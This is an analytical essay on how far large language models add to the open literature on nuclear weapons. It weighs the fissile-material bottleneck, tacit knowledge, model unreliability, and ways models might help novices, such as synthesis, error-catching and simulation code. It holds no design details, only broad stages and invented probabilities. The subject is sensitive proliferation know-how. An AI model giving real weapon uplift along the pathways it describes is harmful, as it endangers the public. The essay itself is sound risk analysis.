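# How Much Language Models Add to the Open Literature on Nuclear Weapons

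## What marginal uplift means and what a nuclear weapon requires

People disagree about how much large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, add to the open literature on nuclear weapons. That literature is everything lawfully published on the weapons and their physics, from textbooks and histories to declassified reports. Some analysts think a model can add little because the basic physics has been public for decades and the material a weapon needs is scarce and guarded. Others answer that a model, unlike a library, can combine sources, catch errors, help with calculations and tailor its guidance to the person asking.

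An example of the sceptical view is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025 and concluded that the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor is access to high-quality nuclear material, not hazardous knowledge. Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, considered how models might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He granted that a model which only lists the steps of a production process probably adds nothing of consequence, since books and the web already provide them. But he thought models could go beyond those sources in certain areas, particularly by writing code for engineering design and simulation. The two claims are compatible, since material may be the main obstacle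 while a model still helps with others. How much that help is worth depends on what a weapon effort involves.

### The stages of a weapon effort

A weapon effort has four broad stages: obtaining fissile material, designing a device, manufacturing it and delivering it to a target. Fissile material here means highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and no nuclear weapon can work without it. Stewart lists eight steps for a programme that starts from nothing. Six concern fissile material: mining uranium, milling it, enriching it, fabricating fuel, running reactors and reprocessing the spent fuel. The other two are designing and experimenting with weapons and explosives, and manufacturing the weapons.

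Uranium ore is fairly common, but only a small fraction of natural uranium is the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a weapon. Raising that fraction, called enrichment, takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It builds up in reactor fuel, and a chemical plant must separate it from highly radioactive waste. Few organisations other than governments can build such plants. Governments hold existing stocks in facilities with several independent layers of protection, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the most sensitive material gets the strictest security. Governments have also reduced their use of highly enriched uranium, according to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017).

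States and other groups therefore face different problems. A state can try to make its own material. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, lists some of what a state would need besides the will: enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a place to build and test, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. A terrorist group has almost none of this. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, considers theft, purchase on a black market and a gift from a state as ways such a group might get a weapon or the material for one, but does not include the group producing the material itself.

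### Marginal uplift, with a worked example

Marginal uplift is the chance of success with a model minus the chance without it. For an actor who would probably succeed anyway, it is the time or skill that the model saves.

Other writers use the word uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common research standards, lists several conflicting senses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute has used it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it for the change in performance between versions of a model, a comparison that doesn't involve people.

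In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to the sense used here, asking how much a model increases a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. However, they measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference, dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people alone, so 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If a person could do nothing without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they would treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. For very unlikely events, a ratio and a difference can give opposite impressions of the same change.

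Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting fissile material and, if it does, a 1 in 10 chance of producing a working device. These numbers are invented for illustration. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out delivery and treats design and manufacture as one step. The group's total chance is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

| Invented case | Chance of material | Chance of a device, given material | Total | Added by the model | Ratio |
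|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | none | 1 |
| Model doubles the chance of a device | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| Model doubles both chances | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,500 | 3 in 10,000 | 4 |

A model that doubles the chance of building a working device once the group has the material also doubles the total chance, but only from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If it also doubles the chance of getting the material, the total rises to 1 in 2,500. If the model doesn't help the group get the material, the total can't exceed 1 in 1,000, even if the model makes a working device certain once the group has it.

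Both camps can correctly cite this arithmetic. People who think models add little can point to the ceiling and the tiny increase below it, while people who worry can point out that the risk has doubled and that the potential harm is enormous. In his own numerical example, Bunn put the cost of one nuclear terrorist attack at $4 trillion. With that figure, an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 is an expected loss of $400 million for each group that tries.

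### Baselines and actors

The invented 1 in 10 describes what the group could do without the model, which depends on the baseline, meaning the tools and help the analyst assumes the group already has. If the baseline is a library, the model's uplift includes finding the right documents as well as explaining them. The uplift is smaller when the group also has web search, which already does much of the finding. A hired expert can do most of what people fear from a model, including answering questions and noticing mistakes. If an expert would have brought the group to 1 in 5 anyway, and the model also brings it only to 1 in 5, the uplift over the expert is zero.

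The hired expert is a realistic comparison for some groups. Al Qaeda repeatedly tried to buy stolen nuclear material and recruit nuclear weapon scientists, according to an article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that two senior Pakistani nuclear weapon scientists met Osama bin Laden to discuss nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone else could arrange such a meeting. A model that only equalled an expert would make a large difference to someone who had no expert to consult.

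Companies and legislators have chosen different baselines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses more than one. Its lowest tier of concern covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. Its next tier, which applies only to biological and chemical threats, depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because, if the baseline were whatever people use today, each new model would be compared with last year's, and many small improvements could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly criticizes many danger thresholds for not specifying whether the person in the baseline already has AI help.

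California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, sets its own baseline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The baseline therefore includes textbooks but not the output of a competitor's chatbot. The exclusion depends on whether the information is available, not on whether a reader could find or understand it. OpenAI has a looser rule of the same kind: novelty is one of five criteria a risk must meet before the company treats it as relevant, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

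The result also depends on the actor. A lone novice, meaning a person with some general technical education and no weapons experience, knows the least and so has the most to learn from a model. But the novice has almost no chance of getting material, so even a large gain in knowledge barely raises the total chance of success. An organised group may know more to begin with and learn less, yet its total chance may rise more because it is more likely to get material. For a state that can make its own material, the chance of getting it is no longer small, so help with the later stages counts nearly in full. That help may save months rather than raise the chance of success, since a determined and wealthy state might well succeed without it.

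Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) separates actors along these lines, though only for chemical and biological weapons. One threshold covers people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one covers teams with expert backing and moderate resources. An earlier version, from March 2025, had a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes, according to the document's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A test on novices cannot establish how much a model would help a state, or vice versa.

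### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The worked example treats the stages as independent, so that changing one number does not affect the other, but this is doubtful. Bunn expects many groups to be opportunistic and to try for material when they think they have a good chance of getting it. He concludes that better security deters attempts as well as defeating them. By the same reasoning, a model might lead to more attempts simply by making a group more confident, even if that confidence was misplaced.

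Groups with better access to material may also be more skilled. Take a hundred groups, again invented, of which ninety-nine have no chance of getting material and one has a 1 in 10 chance. The average is 1 in 1,000, as before. Suppose the average chance of building a device from material is also still 1 in 10, but the one group that could get material is unusually able and has a 1 in 2 chance. The average risk per group is then 1 in 2,000, five times the product of the two averages. Help changes this risk only if it goes to that one group, where it matters a great deal.

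The number of stages also affects the answer. Kwok reports that the political scientist John Mueller divides the task into twenty steps, all of which must succeed. Mueller argues that no single step need be impossible, but that the chance of getting through all of them "could approach impossibility." If the chance of success at each step is 1 in 3, the chance of completing all twenty is about 1 in 3.5 billion. But when there are this many steps, help with every one of them greatly increases the overall chance. Raising the chance at each step from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2 makes the overall chance about 1 in a million, which is more than three thousand times higher but still tiny.

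Nobody has good figures for such calculations. Downes and Hobbs found published estimates of the yearly chance of a nuclear terrorist attack ranging from one in three billion (Mueller's) to more than one in two. They consider such numbers misleading and would use risk models to find where analysts disagree. Used that way, the worked example identifies two points of disagreement: how much a language model raises the chance of a working device, and whether it affects the chance of getting material at all.

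### Published information and usable information

Part of the dispute over the first of those quantities concerns tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice or from experienced colleagues and that written instructions do not fully convey. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued from the history of weapons programmes and the recollections of designers that such knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who later tried to develop them would partly have to reinvent them, whatever written information was available.

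A document is published once anyone may lawfully read it, but it is usable to a particular person only if that person can find it, understand it, judge whether it is right and act on it. The gap between published and usable information is wide for a novice and narrower for a trained physicist. This is one reason people still argue over the Nth Country Experiment, a 1960s American exercise in which young physicists worked from public sources.

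Whether a model can close the gap depends partly on what tacit knowledge is. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some know-how is tacit only because nobody wrote it down, and a model that reasons well from related texts might reconstruct it, or at least answer the question a beginner would have asked a colleague. Other know-how is manual and perceptual skill that people gain only through repetition, and reading a description of it would not make anyone competent. Stewart asked in 2024 whether models can hold and pass on tacit knowledge at all, and left the question open. In the worked example, a model that supplies only facts might barely change the 1 in 10 figure for a group that mainly lacks experience.

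## The case that language models add little

People who expect little from language models usually give three reasons. The redundancy argument is that the information is already public, so a model only repeats it. The bottleneck argument is that fissile material decides who can build a weapon, so knowledge hardly matters. The unreliability argument is that a chatbot makes too many mistakes for anyone to rely on its answers to build a weapon. These arguments are separate, although writers often treat them as one. For example, a perfectly reliable model could still be useless to a group with no fissile material.

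Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, use all three. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency sponsored their study, which looked five to ten years ahead and drew on interviews, a workshop and a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered each of the core nuclear questions. They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up work for people with expertise and resources but does much less for people with neither. Most thought that specialised AI tools, given good data, could help with weapon design, but they expected more modest help from generative AI, which includes language models.

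Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme. They relied on the opinions of experts who advise governments, mostly from the United States and allied countries, because there are few historical cases and little data to analyse. The study did not measure anyone's performance.

### Redundancy

The argument that language models add little is that a model trained on public books and reports only makes the information in them faster to find. Bajema and Zarka describe the science behind nuclear weapons as rather simple and well documented in the open literature. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that a Princeton undergraduate produced a paper design from public information alone as early as 1976.

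One reply to the redundancy argument is that the open literature is incomplete. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers the company tests its models for, accepts that basic design information is public but describes the information and expertise needed for a working weapon as substantial and classified. Sceptics can then argue that a model can't pass on secrets that were never in its training data, a point that AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* attributes to Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist. The redundancy argument is strongest when it combines this point with the original one, that libraries already offer whatever is public.

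The argument that the relevant documents are already public leaves out the gap between published and usable information. It also leaves out answers that are neither published nor classified, but that a capable person could work out from published physics. People using a library have to do that work on their own. Bajema and Zarka themselves think AI could help less experienced states sort through large, complex collections of data for relevant design knowledge. They expect it to be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which have already refined their designs. If having public documents were the same as having usable knowledge, the less experienced states would have nothing to gain from AI either.

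The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public about safety and operations. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that this openness may have carried less risk when people had to request information and piece it together by hand. The public record can therefore become easier to use even if its contents don't change.

Some AI companies have a version of the redundancy argument in their rules. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but not nuclear weapons. One of its four criteria for including a risk is that the outcome must be "net new", meaning that people could not bring it about with existing tools and without general-purpose AI. Meta's test, like OpenAI's version, takes into account the scale of the outcome, who brings it about and at what cost. States have been building nuclear weapons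 since 1945, but a weapon would still be net new if a small group could now build one, or if a poor state could build one for a fraction of the price. Whether they could can't be determined from the age of the technology or a list of published documents.

In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the group of dangers that it measures for each major release and into a group that needs more research. It said a weapon is hard to build because the necessary know-how is secret and because there are physical barriers, including access to fissile material. But it also said, and repeated in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Difficulty in measuring the risk does not show that the risk is small, so the change is not evidence for the sceptics. The company continued to train its models to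 refuse high-risk questions about building weapons, and said it would consult US national security officials on how to assess the danger.

### The bottleneck

The bottleneck argument is older than language models. In *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2002) told a US House subcommittee that making fissile material was well beyond the plausible abilities of terrorist groups. He argued that governments could therefore prevent nuclear terrorism altogether if they could guard all existing stockpiles: "no material, no bomb." He contrasted this with chemical and biological weapons, whose essential ingredients occur in nature.

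In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum applied the same reasoning to AI, naming material as the principal bottleneck. It argued that analysts can more easily identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself in biology and chemistry, while nuclear risks depend more on whether someone can get past the protection around material and facilities. The Forum therefore suggested that testing and strengthening that protection might be a more appropriate focus than the capabilities of AI models.

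The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than its wording suggests. The Forum describes its analysis as preliminary and based on expert discussions. Its workshops concentrated on the theft of material and the sabotage of facilities. They set weapons development aside because progress on that subject requires extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The participants did not test how much a model could add to someone's knowledge of weapon design, so the claim about the bottleneck was more a reason for the workshops' focus than a finding from them.

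The Forum represents AI developers, who would have less to do if attention moved from their models to physical security. It also held the workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which published Bajema and Zarka's study, so the two sources may reflect some of the same expert views. But the claim doesn't depend on either source. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorists' Nuclear Capabilities*, for example, calls acquiring material the "single most difficult step" in building a weapon.

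#### The evidence that material is the barrier

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, spent roughly nine-tenths of its money on building plants and producing fissile material. It cost the United States about $2 billion at the time and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Designing and making the weapons occupied most of the project's famous scientists but used only a small part of its budget. Later programmes could learn from the first one, but they still needed an industrial source of material.

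The Council on Foreign Relations cites Iraq as a country that tried and failed to build nuclear weapons during the 1980s and 1990s despite having ample money, infrastructure, equipment and a dedicated research team. Iraq is an imperfect test because outside interference explains part of its failure. Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981, and international inspectors dismantled much of its programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The Council also lists obstacles besides material, including recruiting experts in many disciplines, obtaining specialised industrial equipment and working safely with hazardous substances. Some of these are problems of knowledge, so Iraq's failure doesn't show that knowledge was plentiful.

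No non-state group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. This would be expected if material were the main barrier, but also if few groups had seriously tried. Bajema and Zarka emphasise the second explanation, arguing that groups have rarely had both the ability and the wish to build such weapons, and that conventional weapons are usually much easier to acquire, use and control. The historical record can't separate the two explanations, because a group that never tries leaves no evidence of what would have stopped it.

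Fissile material is hard for outsiders to obtain because governments guard it. World stocks are large, at more than 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and several hundred tonnes of separated plutonium. Since 1993 governments have reported more than 4,000 incidents of lost, stolen, smuggled or otherwise uncontrolled nuclear and radioactive material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that monitors civilian nuclear programmes. Only a small share involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, mostly in small quantities. This is somewhat reassuring, but the records include only what governments noticed and chose to report, so other material may be missing.

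#### What a group could do with material

Analysts have disagreed for decades about what would happen if a group got enough nuclear material. In 1977 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that a small group with no access to classified literature could possibly design and build a crude weapon for a fraction of a million dollars, provided it already had the material. That condition matters because producing the material had taken most of the Manhattan Project's $2 billion.

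Ten years later Carson Mark, Theodore Taylor and three colleagues distinguished crude weapons from sophisticated ones. They thought that a hastily assembled terrorist group could not produce a sophisticated device, but that a government-supported programme might, given resources, facilities and enough time. The University of Vermont's *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a collection of evidence for student debaters, reproduces the passage. Its title is broader than the passage supports, because a judgement about sophisticated devices doesn't settle whether terrorists could build crude ones.

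Bunn and Wier's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* came closer to the 1977 view. It warned against exaggerating the danger and said a nuclear attack might be among the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt, but it saw "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group would fail once it had a stolen bomb or enough material to make one. The review essay *Nuclear Terrorism* argued that two other studies greatly exaggerated the danger of terrorists acquiring material and expertise and building a weapon from scratch, though it did not consider the danger negligible.

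The older dispute matters here because the easier it is to build a weapon once a group has material, the less a language model can add. If such a group would have a 90% chance of success without help, even a perfect adviser could raise that chance only from 90% to 100%. If it would have a 10% chance, a perfect adviser could raise it from 10% to 100%. The position of the analysts who worried most about terrorists with stolen material therefore gives the most support to the view that models add little. Anyone who holds that view but thinks know-how is a serious obstacle must also argue that a model can't supply the know-how.

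Sceptics sometimes argue both that the design is old and easy and that real expertise takes years to acquire. These claims are compatible if the basic principles are easy and the practical work is hard. But then a model's value depends on how much it can help with the practical work, which can't be judged from the scarcity of material.

#### Where the bottleneck argument stops

The scarcity of fissile material limits the total risk, but a model can still double the risk within that limit. Better security lowers the limit, while neglect, political collapse or a corrupt official could raise it even if AI doesn't change.

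The argument also doesn't apply to anyone who already has material, or to countries that can produce their own. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment counted six countries that had demonstrated nuclear explosives and perhaps two dozen more with the economic and technical means to follow soon. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to matter more to countries newly seeking nuclear weapons than to established nuclear powers. They think it could help the newer countries improve production and, if they obtained proprietary data, refine their designs.

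A group that has stolen or bought enough material has also overcome the main obstacle. It would probably have to work while the authorities searched for it, so saving time might matter more to it than to a state with a secure laboratory. Such a group may never exist, but if one did, the scarcity of material would be no reason to dismiss the help it got from a model.

Finally, the argument assumes that models don't make material easier to obtain. The Forum's workshops treated that as an open question and identified several ways AI might weaken existing security.

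### Unreliability

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Bajema and Zarka consider this a particular problem in weapons work, where much of the relevant data is classified, proprietary or missing. A user without expertise would struggle to tell sound guidance from errors, some of which could endanger the user. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

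*ChatGPT*, an early look at the chatbot by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes the difficulty of checking its answers, using harmless subjects. ChatGPT gave a surprising number of accurate facts about arms control treaties between the United States and Russia, and could name companies that supplied fuel for a Russian type of civilian reactor. But only a reader who knew those subjects exceptionally well could be confident that the answers were right, which limited their value to anyone else.

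The strongest form of the unreliability argument is that only people who hardly need the model can check its answers. Mistakes are also unusually serious in this field, because a group that had spent years getting material might have enough for only one attempt, and might discover an error only when the weapon failed. A cautious group would prefer methods it already trusted. According to Bajema and Zarka's experts, most non-state actors and many states have behaved this way, and analysts tend to overestimate their interest in new methods.

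Many people fall between the expert who needs no help and the beginner who can't check anything. Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it, so a physicist from a neighbouring field might not know where to begin but might recognise a mistake in someone else's reasoning. Books also contain errors, and hired experts misremember things, so the fair comparison is between the mistakes a group would make with a model and those it would make without one.

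The argument also weakens as models improve. The James Martin Center was writing about an early version of ChatGPT, and its observations are now mainly of historical interest. Bajema and Zarka warned in 2025 that progress could quickly make their own assessment outdated. They said it would change if, for example, AI controlled capable robots or models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. If models matched or exceeded human knowledge in every field, they wrote, AI might begin to advance science by itself and reduce the tacit knowledge that weapon work requires.

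A test can also understate what a model can already do. OpenAI treats the result of any single capability test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to get useful work out of the same model. An error rate from one round of tests is therefore a weak basis for predicting what a determined group could achieve a year later.

A model's reliability also depends on the user's resources. Bajema and Zarka explain that a developer can reduce hallucinations by connecting a model to trusted documents or training it further on specialised data. Both take technical skill and carefully prepared data, which well-funded states are much more likely to have than terrorist groups. A state can also employ scientists to check the results. Unreliability is therefore a serious handicap for a novice using a public chatbot, but much less of one for a government with its own model and weapon scientists.

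One part of the argument would hold even if models stopped making factual mistakes. Bajema and Zarka point out that success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in an experiment, and that a good design doesn't prove that anyone can manufacture it. Validating a calculation means checking it against measurements, which someone must have made. If none are public, a model can predict what they would probably show, but its user still has to decide whether to trust the prediction. A state with laboratories can run its own experiments to find out, while a small group with one supply of stolen material has far less opportunity to do so.

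## The case that models give novices what open texts do not

The case for concern starts from the point that novices can't always use published information. A library can't respond when a reader misunderstands a book, but a model can take follow-up questions and explain the same point again in easier terms. The European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) makes one of the bolder versions of the case, arguing that, with AI's help, people who lack the knowledge to produce fissile materials or toxic substances can acquire weapons of mass destruction.

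Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology worries him far more than any other field but that much of his argument also applies to nuclear technology. An argument about explaining a subject to a beginner carries over easily from biology to nuclear technology, but one that relies on easily available ingredients does not. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), citing an industry safety report, write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that several AI companies recently added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. That is weaker than a finding that the models do help, and it doesn't cover nuclear weapons.

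In the most defensible version of the case, a model doesn't need to know any secrets to help a novice in ways that a shelf of books can't. Like a knowledgeable colleague, it could combine scattered sources, catch errors, help with design calculations, and fit its guidance to the user's own questions and mistakes.

### Stewart's five pathways

Stewart, writing for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in February 2024, proposed a framework for judging this kind of help. One of his tests was whether a model has "a distinct and new role" or repackages what is already online. He then described five ways a model might contribute to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

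| Pathway | What the model would do | Stewart's view in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining a production process | List the steps, materials, equipment and expertise | Adds little to books and the web |
| Technical assistance | Diagnose a problem from the user's description, images or log files | Possible with text, and perhaps soon with images and video |
| Simulation code | Write programs that evaluate a design or simulate a step | One of the likeliest places for real help |
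| Designing parts | Produce a working engineering design | Beyond the models of the time |
| Manufacture | Send a design to a manufacturing service | Not yet possible, but likely to follow if models learned to design |

Stewart thought it would usually be disproportionate to stop models from outlining a process. He took simulation code more seriously because many kinds of engineering depend on it and developers had trained models on vast amounts of code. He expected models to help people operate existing specialist software in the short term, and thought they might later make that software unnecessary.

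His account of what models can't do is now badly out of date. He called it foolhardy to rely on a language model for any safety-critical task, and he illustrated the weakness of AI design with his own cover picture, where an image generator had produced gibberish instead of text. He also warned that such limits might disappear quickly. By late 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, running their programs and fixing the faults. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Herzog and colleagues report that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software.

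These advances bear most directly on simulation code and on technical help that a user can get on a screen, and less on making physical objects, which still takes machines, materials and measurements.

### Combining scattered sources

Libraries organise texts by subject, but a practical problem may need facts from several subjects. The relevant texts may use different terms for the same thing, date from different decades or assume different training. A novice may not know that one of the necessary fields exists, and search engines help only if the novice can think of the right search terms.

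The information scientist Don Swanson gave a well-known example from medicine in 1986. Some papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that reduces blood flow to the fingers in the cold. Others reported that fish oil affected the blood in ways that might counteract those changes. Anyone could have read both sets of papers, but they hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the connection. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge."

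A language model is well suited to this kind of work. It is trained on texts from many fields, can match different words for the same idea, and can look up more documents when a question requires them. It can also suggest the name of a field to a user who has only described a problem. Sceptics accept much of this. Bajema and Zarka, for example, think AI's main value to non-state groups and less capable states is quick access to open knowledge and help in understanding standard procedures.

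A model's help matters only if the missing knowledge exists in pieces the model can find, and the novice could not have assembled them with ordinary search. The combined answer must also be correct, and the novice must be able to act on it. Briefly's *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* compares models to the Princeton undergraduate with his paper design, and argues that a model can now do the same kind of synthesis faster. Because the student did it without a model, his example is better evidence that models could save time, or let more people do what he did, than that they make something newly possible.

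Swanson's example also shows a limit of synthesis, since his reading produced a plausible hypothesis that doctors still had to test on patients. A small trial published in 1989 found that fish oil helped people with one form of the condition but not those with another, which the papers Swanson had combined could not have shown.

Of the four claims, the evidence best supports the claim that models synthesize information. How much this helps a weapon effort is harder to judge. A model may add most when no single document contains the answer, but errors are then harder to detect because there is no single source to check against.

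### Catching errors

Readers can't find out from a book that they have misread a sentence or put the wrong number into an equation. A published correction helps only readers who know to look for it, and when two books conflict, a beginner may have no good reason to prefer either.

A model might detect mistakes in the sources by comparing texts or checking whether a statement fits basic physics, though fluent explanations are poor evidence of how well it does this. Mistakes in the user's own work are often easier to find. For example, a student designing a footbridge might enter an angle in degrees into a program that expects radians and get an absurd result. A model that can see the program could find the mistake in seconds, while an engineering textbook would contain the right formula but wouldn't help the student find the mistake.

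The value of such checking depends heavily on how many serious mistakes remain. Suppose a piece of work contains ten mistakes, any one of which would ruin it, and a novice working alone has an even chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If a model raises the chance of catching each mistake to 90%, the chance of catching all ten rises to about 35%. If it raises the chance for each mistake to 99%, the chance of catching all ten is about 90%. These figures are invented and assume that the model adds no mistakes of its own.

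This arithmetic helps to explain why people disagree about unreliable models. With a model that catches nine mistakes in ten, this novice would still probably fail, as the sceptics say. But the chance of error-free work would be several hundred times higher than without the model, and a further improvement that looks small on a test could make success likely.

The calculation also treats the mistakes as independent, which they may not be. If many documents repeat the same false statement, a model trained on them might make the same error every time. Asking the same model again would then add little protection. A second expert with different training, or a measurement, would be a better check.

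Error correction helps only if the model removes more serious mistakes than it introduces, and if the novice follows its good corrections without accepting its bad ones. It matters most to a group with material for only one attempt. In ordinary engineering, people can try again after a failure, so an early warning mainly saves time and money.

### Helping with design calculations

A textbook can give an equation and work through an example, but readers still have to choose a method for their own problem, write the program, and find out why it has stopped. Specialist software does some of this, but its manuals are usually written for people who already know the subject.

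A model could help at each of these points. It could turn a description in ordinary language into a program, set up existing software, and explain the output to someone who has never seen anything like it. For a novice who understands the problem but can't program, this could replace months of study or a hired programmer. A physicist who already writes simulations gains less, but might still work faster.

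A homeowner who wants to estimate how much heat the house loses in winter can have a model write a suitable program in minutes. The owner still has to supply the room sizes and insulation quality, and if those figures are wrong, the program will run smoothly but give a wrong answer. An experienced heating engineer might notice that the result was implausible. The owner could also do a simple validation by comparing the result with last year's fuel bill.

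Help with calculation therefore matters only if calculation was an obstacle, the user has suitable data, and someone can tell whether the answer describes the real object. The first condition matters more now that models can do much of the coding. Models would add little if cheap computers and public software had already made calculation easy, but they could add a good deal if the real obstacle was a shortage of people able to use such software.

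### Guidance fitted to the user

Authors write for an imagined reader and leave out what they expect that reader to know. A novice may lack that knowledge, and more books may not help, because confused people often can't say what they don't understand.

A model can adjust its answers to what the person already knows and prompt them for more details. If a user describes a failed attempt, the model can suggest likely causes and a way to tell them apart. Stewart's example of technical assistance was diagnosing flaws in the finish of a machined metal part. Governments already distinguish this kind of help from publishing a document. Stewart points out that export controls cover technical assistance with weapons and with technologies that have both civilian and military uses, so a company might breach them if its chatbot gives such help to foreigners. American export rules generally exempt published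 information.

Human experts can give the same help, but a novice planning a crime would have trouble asking them, because an expert might refuse or call the police. A chatbot seems more private, but companies monitor for misuse and train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so the advantage over a human expert may be smaller than it looks.

#### Evidence from teaching

Research on tutoring gives some idea of how much individual guidance helps in ordinary subjects. In a 2011 review, the education researcher Kurt VanLehn found that human tutors raised students' results by about 0.79 standard deviations compared with no tutoring, and that computer tutors that responded to each step of a student's work raised them by about 0.76. These programs predated language models and covered narrow subjects, but they show that software can provide much of the benefit of a human tutor by responding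 to each student's work.

Studies of language models have had more varied results. In an experiment with 194 Harvard physics students, published in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned about twice as much with an AI tutor as in well-designed classroom teaching, and in less time. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students mathematics practice with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed for tutoring, or neither. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. But on a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without a chatbot, while those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as that group.

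The Turkish experiment distinguishes doing better with help from learning to do without it. Someone who can keep consulting a model may not need to learn much, so the poor exam results are only partly reassuring. They matter more for work done away from a screen and for judging whether the model is wrong, because a user who has relied on the model instead of reasoning through the problems is poorly prepared for both.

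A larger difference between a classroom and a weapon effort is that the researchers in both experiments gave the AI tutors correct solutions in advance. A novice working from the open literature on weapons has no such solutions, and the model may not either. The students' teachers had also chosen the problems and put them in a sensible order. Trials on biological tasks come closer to the question, because participants do unfamiliar technical work.

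#### Who would gain most

The claim that models can tailor guidance is also the most direct challenge to the importance of tacit knowledge. A colleague passes on experience partly by noticing what a beginner is doing wrong, and a model can sometimes do the same from a description or photograph. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can put some expert insight into words and suggest ways to fix problems, but they don't think it can replace dexterity or the ability to improvise when a delicate task goes wrong. The experts they interviewed saw the most value in pairing AI with skilled people, who can interpret its answers and spot its errors.

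Bajema and Zarka conclude that, for biological weapons, AI most helps state programmes and trained scientists who lack specific knowledge of weapons. The same pattern seems plausible in nuclear work, since people with some training can catch more of a model's mistakes. If so, some novices would gain much more than others, and the least educated would not necessarily gain the most.

### Whether models can replace skilled staff

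Allison and Herzog (2025) go further in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, writing that language models may soon substitute for the skilled people a state has needed to design a nuclear weapon and conceal the work. Models trained on scientific literature and technical manuals might guide less experienced staff through tasks that once required specialists. Allison and Herzog suggest that, in the worst case, the most advanced systems could rival whole weapon design teams within a few years, especially by reducing the need for tacit knowledge.

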